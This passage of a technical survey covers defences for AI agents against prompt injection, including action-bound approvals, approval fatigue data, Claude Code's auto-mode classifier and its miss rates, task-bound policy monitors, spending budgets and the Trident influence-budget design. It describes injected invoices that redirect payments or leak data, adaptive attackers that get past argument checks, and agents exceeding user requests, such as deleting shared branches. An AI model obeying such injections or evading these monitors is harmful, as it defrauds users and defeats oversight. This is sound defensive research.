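| Separate channel | The owner confirms in the bank's app, which the assistant cannot operate | The agent or a script approves the payment |
| Exact action | The screen takes the amount and account number from the parsed command | The model's summary says "pay the usual supplier" |
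| Source of the arguments | The screen states that the account number came from an outside email | The fraud looks like any other bill |
| Single use | The approval covers one payment | The agent pays twice |
| Expiry | The approval lapses after ten minutes | The agent pays next week, after the owner has learned of the fraud |

According to VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions*, LayerX recommends a similar measure for browser agents: tying each sensitive approval to a specific action, with a one-time token that can't be replayed.

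The earlier rule for GitHub tied an approval to the text that an agent may read. An approval of an action needs a different record. Let $u$ be the user, $a$ the complete action with all its arguments, $n$ a number that the software accepts only once, $t$ the expiry time, and $H$ a hash function. The record is

$$G = (u,\; H(a),\; n,\; t).$$

Just before the agent carries out an action $a'$, ordinary code checks that $H(a') = H(a)$, that $n$ is unused and that $t$ has not passed. If even one digit of the account number has changed, the hashes differ and the code blocks the payment.

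The hash covers only what is in $a$. If $a$ is a command to run a script, someone could change the script after the user approves the command, so $a$ must also include the script's contents. *Approval Laundering* (2026) measured gaps between what users approve and what Claude Code then runs. It found a gap in all 20 runs of its timing test and in 9 of 20 runs for changed arguments.

A user may learn very little from seeing the exact command, as with the ordinary test command that ran Adversa's altered build file. A better screen would list the files the command will change, although software often cannot work this out in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests also showing whether the user can undo the action. One of the screens in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) links each request to the agent's earlier steps, because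 several permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result.

All of this makes approvals slower to read, and the single-use rule makes them more frequent. Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve an action once or grant permission for a whole session. Session-long permission avoids many interruptions, but an injection that arrives later in the session can also use it.

### How often people catch a dangerous request

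Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a better test is whether people refuse a dangerous one. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

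Fatigue made this worse. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, though, because testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early on. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer would, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces prompts. Real users may therefore refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands.

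Reports of actual damage also suggest that approval often fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the action had gone through on automatic approval, which users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. Automatic approval is common. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off.

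*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that people may repeatedly approve an action out of habit or delivery pressure rather than growing trust. If a tool stops asking about an action because the user has approved it twenty times, the user may not have thought about any of those approvals.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans may deserve rejection more often, so the two rates do not directly measure how carefully users review each. But a plan describes the work in terms of the user's goal, which makes it much easier to judge than a shell command.

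### Sandboxes and standing rules

One way to reduce fatigue is to stop asking about actions that can do little harm. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in internal use. At that rate, a session with 100 prompts would have 16, well below the 50 after which testers did worst. The remaining prompts mostly concern actions that cross the sandbox's boundary, so they deserve more attention.

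Users can also decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan compared three ways of controlling an agent's actions with 113 people who had no professional software background. The first group was asked to approve each action, and the second had a model review actions for them. The third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each person supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

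The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but gave the weakest protection. People with standing rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than people who reviewed every action and 14.5 points less than the automatic reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Users had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

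Fewer prompts therefore did not make people more careful. The designs differed in several ways, so the reason is unclear from the study. The study also did not involve an attacker. Yan counted every action outside the original request as excessive, but some participants may have wanted those extra actions.

People who reviewed every action in Yan's study blocked roughly 60% of the excessive ones, far more than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, about everyday matters such as spending and deleting, while Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad shell command in a long series. Human approval seems to work much better for a few requests in plain language than for a long stream of technical ones.

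### A classifier that approves actions

Auto mode has been the default in Claude Code for many Anthropic customers since August 2026. In auto mode, a second language model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design.

Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder proceed without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a *classifier*, a model that allows or blocks each one. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that its tools returned. A malicious web page therefore cannot address the classifier directly, and the agent cannot use explanations to persuade it. However, the classifier also cannot check where a value in a tool call came from, such as whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

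The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. It then re-examines any action it flagged, using step-by-step reasoning. This second check reduces the share of harmless actions it blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%, but lets through some dangerous actions that the quick check had caught. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. Separate software scans the text that tools return and warns the agent about likely injections.

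| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the classifier | Missed 7% |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

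Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But Anthropic's latest models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09% with no added safeguards, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The same test shows the effect of automatic review more clearly in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed 19.03% of the injections with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own automatic reviewer.

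### Whether the classifier is an independent control

The classifier has one property of a reference monitor, because software outside the agent sends it every action in the reviewed categories. But it is not an independent control, because it is a language model reading tool calls that an attacker may have written. Anthropic acknowledges that any probabilistic defence will miss some attacks.

Ordinary code limits how often the agent can try. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, and in the original design it ends the run if nobody is there to ask. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed about 20% of the time, and at least one of twenty about 77%. Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, so these figures probably overstate the risk in normal use.

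The classifier also relies on the user's messages being genuine. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, it now runs by default in the browser extension and checks each action against what the user asked for. If another extension could still forge the click, the built-in task would look like the user's request, and reading the inbox would match it. Anthropic reports that with these safeguards, no injection succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% did against Fable 5. Those tests used instructions hidden in web content, so they do not measure resistance to a forged trigger.

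### When to ask a person

A person can stop a harmful action that nobody wrote a rule for. Anthropic built its set of 52 real cases partly from actions that its employees had refused. In one incident from its log, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a code project). Claude tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A rule against all such deletions would block legitimate work, but the user knows which branches they meant.

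People are much less reliable at catching a fraudulent request when it looks plausible and the screen describes it accurately. Suppose the approval screen for the invoice correctly shows the supplier's name, the amount, the new account number and the email it came from. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so the owner could read every word and still approve the fraud. To catch it, the owner would have to phone the supplier on a number the firm already had. Few people will do that for every invoice, but they might do it for each new account if the software refused payments to all unregistered accounts and asked for approval only when someone wanted to add one.

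Whether a person or a classifier should review an agent's actions depends on how careful the person would be. Anthropic says that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn the checks off, but arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. An agent working overnight has nobody to ask, so it would have to leave such changes until morning and would save its owner less time.

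## A policy monitor in front of the tools: which control stops which attacker

A person can carefully review only a few of an agent's actions, so software has to decide the rest. A *policy monitor* is ordinary code that can do this by checking each tool call against fixed rules before the tool runs. If the agent can reach its tools only through this code, the code is a reference monitor. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested such monitors against five attackers and measured what a human reviewer and taint tracking add.

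### Twelve tools and five attackers

Five of the 12 tools in the experiment only read. They fetch web pages, open files and emails, query a database and list files. The attacker's text enters through these tools. The other seven have side effects, such as sending an email, deleting a file, running a shell command or changing a *setpoint*, the target value for an industrial machine. An attack succeeds if one of these seven does something the user's request did not authorise.

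The researchers also rate harm from 0 to 10 by the worst action in a run. Writing to a file scores 3, sending an email 5, running a shell command 8, changing a setpoint 9, and sending out confidential data 10. They call a score of 8 or higher severe.

The attackers differ in skill and persistence:

- a naive attacker plants a plain instruction
- an impostor falsely claims authority
- a third attacker disguises the instruction or imitates the markers around outside text
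- an adaptive attacker makes up to 25 attempts, varies the details of each call and remembers what the monitor blocked
- a fully compromised model obeys every injection and tries every attack in the researchers' collection

Only an independent control can stop the compromised model, because training and prompting cannot make it refuse. The researchers assume that the monitor, the tools and the approval channel are sound, so the experiment does not cover faults like the forged click in Claude for Chrome.

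They built four monitors of increasing strictness and collected 33 attack variants that would do harm if a tool ran them.

| Monitor | Harmful variants it would admit |
|---|---|
| Allowlist of tools for the task | 27 of 33 |
| Basic checks on arguments | 18 of 33 |
| Argument checks hardened against unusual spellings and formats | 6 of 33 |
| Task-bound policy: only the calls this request needs, and limits on sending data out after confidential reads | 1 of 33 |

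A basic check might look for the approved address in an email's recipient field and accept a list that also contains the attacker's address. The monitor and the mail program then parse the field differently, a fault that GuardFall also found in shell filters. Testing with a fixed set of attacks can miss this weakness. In simulation, the adaptive attacker beat the basic checks on 85% of tasks and the hardened checks on 31%, but both kinds of check did equally well against attackers who never varied the arguments.

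### One request through the monitor

In an invented example, the owner of a firm asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's web page and email the summary to Dana, the bookkeeper. Before the assistant reads the page, software records that the owner has permitted it to fetch that page and send one email to Dana. The page contains an instruction to email a copy of the summary to an outside address. The model follows the instruction and proposes that email.

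| Proposed email | Tool | Recipient | Origin of the arguments | Owner's grant | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary to the outside address | Permitted | Not Dana | Address and text from the page | Does not cover it | Refuse |
| Summary to Dana | Permitted | Dana | Address from the owner, text from the page | Covers it | Send |
| Summary to Dana with a fraudulent link | Permitted | Dana | Address from the owner, text from the page | Covers it | Send, or hold for review |

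If the owner had asked only for a summary, the grant would not include the email tool, and the monitor would refuse the call at the first check. Here the tool is permitted, so the decision depends on the recipient. The monitor also has a separate reason to refuse, based on where the address came from, which would apply even if the owner had carelessly allowed email to any recipient.

The monitor can't tell the second email from the third. Both go to the right person, and the text of both comes from the page, as it must in a summary. Taint tracking can send such emails to a reviewer, but it would send the legitimate ones too.

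### The controls alone and combined

The main comparison is a simulation. The tools and monitors are working code, but separate formulas determine whether the model follows an injection and whether the reviewer notices a bad request.

| Controls | Adaptive attacker succeeds | Compromised model succeeds | Compromised model's severe actions | Its average harm | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
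| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10.00 | 100% |
| Marked outside text and a detector model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10.00 | 96% |
| Task-bound policy | 8% | 23% | 0% | 0.69 | 98% |
| Human approval and taint tracking, no policy | 64% | 100% | 100% | 10.00 | 99% |
| Policy and human approval | 8% | 23% | 0% | 0.69 | 97% |
| All three | 3% | 9% | 0% | 0.26 | 97% |

The experiment has no result for taint tracking alone, because it uses taint tracking only to decide which extra calls go to the reviewer. It also has no result for human approval alone.

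The policy stopped every severe action, even those attempted by the compromised model. The attacks that still succeeded used permitted actions, such as writing a false report to the right file or putting a fraudulent link in an email to the right person. Stricter checks on tool-call arguments would not stop these attacks.

Adding a reviewer to the policy changed nothing when the reviewer received only severe actions, because the policy had already blocked those. Taint tracking produced the improvement by also sending file changes and emails to the reviewer if the agent had read outside text. This raised the reviewer's load from 0.31 to 0.57 requests per ordinary task.

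Without a policy, the compromised model got severe actions past the reviewer by asking repeatedly. The simulated reviewer catches 90% of bad requests at first and fewer as requests pile up. Even when its catch rate did not fall, a severe action got through in 93% of runs, since each request had a small chance of being approved. Refusing everything after the first request in a run cut severe actions without a policy from 100% to 17%, but it also cut ordinary completion from 99.5% to 95.4%. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a gentler limit, in which each request, even a refused one, makes later ones harder to get approved for a while.

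Taint tracking also fails in practice when a model rewrites what it reads and software cannot match the new text to its source. The simulation avoids this by marking a whole session once outside text enters it. That is safe but coarse, since an email assistant reads outside text in almost every session. When Aljumaily and colleagues turned the tracking off, average harm returned to 0.69, the level of the policy alone. A team can therefore add taint tracking without relying on it, as long as the policy does not depend on the marks.

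### The runs with real models

The researchers repeated the policy tests with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested each defence on 156 attacks and 78 ordinary runs per model. They did not test human approval or taint tracking on these models, so the evidence for those controls comes only from simulation.

| Defence | 1.5B: attacks that succeeded | 1.5B: ordinary tasks completed | 7B: attacks that succeeded | 7B: ordinary tasks completed |
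|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 50% | 86% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 59% | 55% | 100% |
| Marked outside text and a detector model | 10% | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| Allowlist of tools | 42% | 78% | 67% | 99% |
| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 68% | 22% | 95% |
| Task-bound policy | 1% | 71% | 8% | 99% |

With the task-bound policy in place, the smaller model still proposed the attacker's call in 64% of attacks and the larger model in 84%. The monitor blocked nearly all of these calls. The only attacks that got through were on one task, in which the agent wrote a false pressure reading into a report it was supposed to write. The larger model did this in all 12 of its attempts at that task, and the smaller model did it twice.

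The detector did better than the policy on the larger model, which contradicts the simulation's assumption that such defences weaken against a persistent attacker. But the attacks were fixed, like PIPETTE's prewritten ones, so the detector's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do against an attacker who adapts.

The policy also made the smaller model more useful. Without a monitor, that model made unauthorised calls in 40% of runs with no attacker, and blocking those calls often let it finish the task.

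Two features of the experiment exaggerate the policy's benefit. The policy permits exactly the actions that the scoring counts as authorised, so a near-perfect result is partly built in. The Qwen models are also far easier to mislead than current frontier models, which makes the gap between proposed and executed attacks look unusually large. The more general finding is that the policy limited which attacks could succeed, and this limit stayed the same when the model followed injected instructions more often.

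### Where to put the check

In the experiment, every call passed through the monitor. Developers of a real system have to ensure this themselves, and Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to place the check. A check close to the model has more information about the task, but one close to the resource is harder to bypass.

| Place | What the check can use | Who can get around it |
|---|---|---|
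| Prompt | The whole context | Anyone whose text the model follows |
| Agent's runtime | The request, earlier steps and the origin of arguments | A helper agent or script that calls the tool by another route |
| Gateway in front of a service | The credential, the action and its arguments | An agent that can connect to the service directly, or a stranger whose instruction produces a valid request |
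| Receiving service | The final request and the account | Nobody can skip it, but a stranger's instruction passes if it arrives with a valid credential |

Surapani and colleagues do not count the prompt as an enforcement point. In the example with Dana, the runtime can refuse the outside address. But if the agent also has a shell and the mail password, a script could send the email without going through the runtime. The mail service should therefore apply a cruder rule of its own, such as accepting only approved recipients from the agent's account, although the firm would then have two lists to maintain.

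The receiving service could make better decisions if each request included a description of the task along with a credential. Existing platforms mostly do not provide this. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, every call passes through the company's permission system, but the credential identifies the agent's role, not the person who made the request. When one agent calls another, it uses the role's general permissions rather than a narrower set for the task.

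### Seven requirements

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and derived seven requirements for authorising an agent's actions. They present the list as a proposal for others to criticise and extend.

| Requirement | For an assistant that pays invoices |
|---|---|
| Attribution | The firm can trace each payment to the person who asked for it |
| Explicit delegation | The grant names the action, payee, purpose and time limit in a form that software can check |
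| Narrowing | A helper agent never receives more power than the agent that called it |
| Limits on accumulation | Permitted steps cannot add up to more than the task allows |
| Expiry and revocation | Cancelling the job stops payments that are still pending |
| Runtime enforcement | A control outside the model can refuse each call |
| Tamper-resistant records | The assistant cannot alter the log of its actions |

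They suggest that a company with one agent and a fixed set of tools begin with attribution, enforcement and records, and add the rest as its system grows. That order is risky for an agent that spends money, because even a single agent can exceed a budget.

### Small permitted payments that add up

The largest gap that Surapani and colleagues found in their review was in limiting accumulation. They rated ten families of mechanisms, from login credentials to sandboxes, and none met this requirement more than partially. Their main concern is accumulated information, because an assistant allowed to read a calendar, a location history and a list of contacts can infer relationships that no single source reveals.

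Money is easier to count. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that needs approval for purchases above $100 and may spend at most $250 a day.

| Purchase | Price | Within $100? | Total for the day | Within $250? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $90 | Yes | $90 | Yes |
| Second | $90 | Yes | $180 | Yes |
| Third | $90 | Yes | $270 | No |

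A check that examines one purchase at a time approves all three, however accurate it is. The monitor needs a running total that the model cannot change. Let $S$ be the amount already spent, $R$ the amount reserved for payments in progress, $c$ the proposed payment and $B$ the limit. The monitor allows the payment only if

$$S + R + c \le B,$$

and it adds $c$ to $R$ in the same step. The reservation matters when agents work in parallel. After the second purchase, two helpers might each propose a $60 payment at the same moment. If both compare their payment with the $180 already spent, both find room, and the day's total reaches $300.

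Kurady and colleagues point out that the total is only as accurate as the records behind it. If the same buyer appears under two account names, the software keeps two totals, and each can stay within the limit even if their sum exceeds it.

Bankr's daily cap applies this idea to one wallet, but a company may have many agents with different powers. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company that would tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses in a day. A price alert prompted them all to buy at once. Every purchase passed the limits on individual orders, yet losses averaged 2.4 times the tolerance. With 1,000 agents, losses reached 48 times the tolerance. A shared budget that reserved money before each order kept every run within the tolerance. A rule that stopped all buying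 once losses reached the tolerance acted too late, because orders had already gone out.

The shared budget allowed only 14% of the orders in the rush, and some of those it rejected may have been worth accepting. It also requires an estimate of the potential loss from every action. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler counted 52% of each order's value against the budget, because the simulated loss would exceed that share only one time in twenty. Nobody has a comparable figure for a deleted file or a leaked email, and the paper leaves reliable estimates as an open problem.

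A budget does not give the user priority over the attacker either. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an injected email that uses up the sending allowance, after which the monitor refuses the user's own reply. The grant must still specify which calls may use the budget.

When a parent agent hands work to a helper, it creates another loophole if both can spend the same allowance. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, moves part of the parent's allowance to the helper instead of copying it. An early version accepted negative transfers, so a parent could increase its own allowance by delegating work, but the developers fixed this in the next version.

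To limit leaks, *L3M* (2026) proposes deducting from an agent's allowance whenever it reads confidential data. The amount it reads then limits how much it can leak, however it disguises the output. This removes the need to track data through the model, but an agent that reads a large file for a legitimate reason may use up its allowance without disclosing anything.

### Certificates drawn from the user's request

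The task-bound policy used grants that the researchers had prepared for each task, but a product has to derive them from what the user types. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, propose an *intent certificate*, a short-lived record that a server creates from the user's message. It lists the kinds of action the user asked for, the records and amounts involved, whether a person must review the result, and when it expires. Emails, web pages and tool outputs cannot contribute to it.

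If $A$ is the set of actions that the agent's standing permissions allow and $C$ is the set that the certificate allows, the agent may take only actions in

$$A \cap C.$$

A mistaken certificate therefore cannot give the agent a power it lacked, but it may leave the agent with more power than the request needs.

The server first removes tools that the request does not justify. If a user asks for a summary of recent records, the server removes the export tool from the agent's list and refuses the call if the model tries it anyway. The server then checks the values in each remaining call. For example, a user who asks for a new entry of 23.50 has not authorised one of 2,350. If the user wants to find duplicate records and delete one, the first certificate covers only the search. The server issues a second certificate for the deletion after the user picks a record.

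Zhu and Wang had three open models write certificates and propose actions in 306 trials. In the 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, no unauthorised action went through, but the server accepted 40 unauthorised drafts for a person to review. None of the 108 ordinary trials finished without review. The absence of harmful actions is therefore weak evidence that the system can tell good requests from bad ones.

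The certificates were only part of the reason for the poor completion rate. In 67 of the ordinary trials the model produced a malformed call, and in 36 it produced a legitimate draft that was awaiting review. The models were also bad at writing precise limits. In a separate test they identified the kind of action correctly 73% to 85% of the time, but the exact records only 18% to 58% of the time. In 24 of the 40 unsafe drafts, the proposed entry exceeded the user's request, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to block it. Stricter rules, which Zhu and Wang later applied to the recorded trials, would have rejected all 40 unsafe drafts but also 21 of the 36 legitimate ones.

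### Policies that are hard to write

These results support a common objection to policy monitors, that someone has to write the rules and strict rules block useful work. Surapani and colleagues add that having the agent's own model write the rules is circular, because text that misleads the model could also lead it to write looser rules. Zhu and Wang reduce this risk by excluding outside text from the certificate, but the limits can still be wrong.

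How much a policy monitor interferes with legitimate work depends heavily on the setting. The task-bound policy hardly affected ordinary tasks in the experiment by Aljumaily and colleagues, but they wrote both the 13 tasks and the rules. In INFUSE, where the agent wrote free-form shell commands, the Progent policy system sharply reduced the useful work of three models. A monitor that refuses everything would get a perfect security score, yet Surapani and colleagues complain that studies almost always omit the rate of wrongful refusals.

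Good rules seem to interfere with ordinary tasks much less than bad ones. Zhu and Wang also ran 102 ordinary tasks with certificates they had written themselves. Of these, 43% finished without review, the same share as with no certificates, although the server sent a clarification request in another 14%.

Many firms can write such rules by hand because their agents repeat the same few jobs. An assistant that pays invoices needs only one template, and an industrial setpoint has a known safe range. Rules for open-ended work are harder to write, especially when the next step depends on something the agent hasn't read yet. For that work, a firm could start with rules for the few tools that pay, send or delete, and restrict reading tools only if they can reach confidential data.

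An incomplete policy still helps. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, the compromised model caused average harm of 1.62 when each policy rule had an 80% chance of being present, compared with 0.69 under the full policy and 10 with no policy. Adding human approval and taint tracking to the incomplete policy lowered the average to 0.80. Despite the low average, the harm could be serious if the payments rule is missing, so the firm should write that rule first.

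Zhu and Wang's design also includes a trial mode, in which the server records what it would have refused but blocks nothing. A firm can use it to find rules that would block legitimate work before enforcing them. The policy provides no protection during the trial, so the owner should approve every payment until it ends.

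## Trident: letting untrusted data influence a plan within limits

A user might reasonably tell an agent to "take care of what the caterer's email asks for", but nobody can write exact rules for this request in advance, because the work depends on the email's contents. A task-bound policy starts from the user's words, which here include no payee, amount or list of jobs. *Trident* (November 2026) describes an agent that can work on such requests while limiting how far a stranger's text can change its plan.

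Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a definition of these tasks. Let $D$ be the set of things the mailbox might contain, and $S(d)$ the sequences of tool calls and final answers that solve the task when it contains $d$. The task is *data-independent* if one sequence works whatever the contents:

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S(d) \neq \varnothing.$$

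A task is *data-independent* if the same tool calls work whatever the data contains, and *data-dependent* otherwise. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, since the same two calls always work. Adding a meeting to the calendar if one of those emails requests it is data-dependent. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that general-purpose agents cannot avoid data-dependent tasks. Even a request to plot last week's sales may need a new plan if the billing service has changed its interface.

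The caterer request leaves some details open, but it specifies the sender, the event and the account to pay from. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies only where to find the instructions, so no policy can reliably separate the user's intent from an attacker's.

### CaMeL, FIDES and Progent

In April 2023, Willison proposed the *dual LLM pattern*, in which one model plans without seeing untrusted text and another reads that text but has no tools. Two systems from 2025 developed the idea.

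CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in March 2025, has the planning model write a complete program from the user's request before the agent reads any data. Untrusted data can then select among the program's branches but cannot add new ones, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026). Software also tracks where each value came from and checks it before each tool call. To handle the caterer's email, the planning model would need to write a branch for everything a caterer might ask. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to agents that operate a screen. The programs averaged about 40 branches and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Writing branches in advance suits screens better than open-ended email requests, because cookie banners and login pages are predictable.

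FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. It hides untrusted results in variables, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading. If the planner needs information from a result, an isolated model can answer in a fixed format. A policy may let a yes-or-no answer influence an important action, because it carries only one bit. But FIDES keeps no running total, so twenty such answers could carry twenty bits. If the planner instead opens the full text, FIDES treats its later decisions as untrusted and blocks important calls. Many of the failures that Costa and colleagues examined were banking tasks in which the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a successor that gives the planner the rules in advance and lets it ask a person to vouch for a piece of data.

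*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the planner read everything but restricts its tool calls. A model writes rules from the user's request and revises them as results arrive. A *solver*, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether each revision permits any call that the old rules forbade. If it does, the revision needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically. On the AgentDojo benchmark, this cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every revision approved.

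Progent suits the caterer request better than a fixed plan does, because permissions can grow as the agent learns what the job involves. But the model that revises the rules also reads the email, so an injection can lead it to propose a wider rule. A person who approves a general rule about payments may never see the fraudulent payment it later permits.

### Three models and a monitor

Trident splits the agent among three language models, and ordinary code, a reference monitor, checks everything they produce.

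| Component | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The user's request, tool descriptions, and whatever the monitor releases | Propose tool calls and questions |
| Reader | Untrusted text, with one question or form at a time | Fill in a fixed answer form |
| Policy writer | The user's request, the administrator's rules and tool descriptions | Draft rules before the agent reads any data |
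| Monitor | All of the above | Allow a call, refuse it or ask the user |

An injection may completely fool the reader, but the reader has no tools and starts each query with an empty context, so the attacker gains only control of its answers. The policy writer never receives those answers or the planner's proposals. If a proposed call matches no rule, the monitor refuses it or asks the user. It does not ask the policy writer for a new rule, because untrusted text may have shaped the proposal.

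### What an answer costs

When the agent opens the email, the planner receives a *handle*, which names the source of the text without showing any of it. The planner can have a tool use the text, for instance as the body of a message. To learn anything about the text, the planner has to send the reader a question with a fixed set of possible answers. For each answer with $n$ possible values, the monitor deducts $\log_2 n$ bits from an *influence budget*, $\beta$.

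| Question about the email | What the planner receives | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Does it contain an invoice? | Yes or no | 1 bit |
| Which of eight categories fits it? | One category | 3 bits |
| Which of three vendors sent it, if any? | A vendor or "none" | 2 bits |
| How many requests does it make, up to seven? | A number from 0 to 7 | 3 bits |
| What is the amount due? | A handle | 0 bits |
| What would be a suitable reply? | A handle | 0 bits |

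The number of bits counted for a question depends on how many answers were possible, not on which one came back. Trident's own version of the vendor question counts as 1.58 bits because it offers the three vendors without "none". The count is slightly lower, but a reader looking at an invoice from a fourth company must then name the wrong vendor or fail to answer. The planner cannot obtain an account number this way, because the monitor rejects questions that ask for verbatim text as a visible answer.

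A success or failure message can also reveal information about hidden data. If the monitor refuses a payment because a hidden amount is too large, the refusal gives the planner information about that amount. Each such message therefore uses one bit of a separate *feedback budget*, $\sigma$. The monitor reserves that bit before it examines the hidden data. If the budget is too low, the planner receives the same notice whatever the data contains.

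Taint tracking alone would stall the job, because every decision after the planner's first question would be marked as tainted. Trident still marks data, so a rule can require that an account number come from a trusted source. For the planner's decisions, it instead counts how many bits of untrusted data influence them.

### Rules written before the email is read

A Trident policy is a *finite automaton*, a set of states with permitted steps between them. Each step names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and the automaton can save values for later checks. For the caterer request, the first policy lets the agent read Jane's email and then reply to the saved sender. Because the automaton keeps track of earlier calls, it can also allow exactly one payment, which prevents the kind of accumulation that Kurady and colleagues describe.

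Trident has three layers of policy. The administrator writes the *root policy* once for all tasks of a given type, and neither the agent nor the user can change it. In the example, it allows payments of up to $5,000 to any of three vendors on file, and mail to colleagues and vendor contacts. The policy writer then drafts a *task ceiling* for this request, which allows one payment, and mail to Jane and one vendor contact. The *task policy* sets what the agent may do at the moment, and at first it allows no payments.

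Before the agent reads anything, a solver checks that each layer fits inside the next. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ could allow, then

$$A(P_{\text{task}}) \subseteq A(P_{\text{ceiling}}) \subseteq A(P_{\text{root}}).$$

It performs the same check on whole sequences of calls.

The payee is still unknown, so the policy contains a *template*, a rule with a blank in it. This one permits a single payment of up to $5,000 to account $\theta$ if $\theta$ comes from a vendor record. The administrator writes the templates, and the policy writer can select or tighten them but not loosen them. The monitor fills in the blank during the task. The solver has already checked every value that could go there, so an attacker can at most influence which of the approved versions takes effect.

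### From the email to the payment

Jane, the user's manager, has forwarded the caterer's invoice for a team event. An attacker has added to the invoice a false claim that the caterer's bank details have changed and a request for the agent to send the attendee list, with colleagues' dietary and access needs, to an outside address.

1. The policy writer drafts the ceiling, the first policy and the choice of templates, and the solver checks them.
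2. The agent reads the email. The planner receives a handle, at no charge.
3. The planner sends the reader a form that asks whether there is an invoice, which vendor sent it, what the amount is and what a suitable reply would be. The reader processes the whole email, including the attacker's additions. The planner learns that there is an invoice and that the vendor is Panera. The amount and the reply stay behind handles.
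4. The planner looks up Panera in the vendor records. The monitor copies the account number and contact address from the record into the templates.
5. The planner proposes to pay the hidden amount to that account. The monitor checks the source of the account number, the $5,000 limit and the number of earlier payments, and the payment goes through. The template has now been used up.
6. The agent replies to the caterer and tells Jane that the job is done.

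At step 5, the planner could still mistakenly ask the reader to extract the account number from the email and then propose to pay that account. The root policy blocks the payment because the number came from untrusted text. It also blocks sending the attendee list to an address that is not on file. The monitor doesn't ask the user for approval in either case, so a busy person cannot approve either action by mistake.

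If the caterer also charges a legitimate small damage fee, a second payment to Panera's usual account satisfies the root policy but exceeds the ceiling. The monitor therefore shows the user the exact call, and the user's approval allows that call once.

### How many plans an attacker can choose between

Trident's main theorem concerns the *observable trace*, the record of what the planner proposed, what replies it received and which calls ran. With the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and the models' randomness held fixed, an attacker can select among at most

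$$2^{\beta+\sigma}$$

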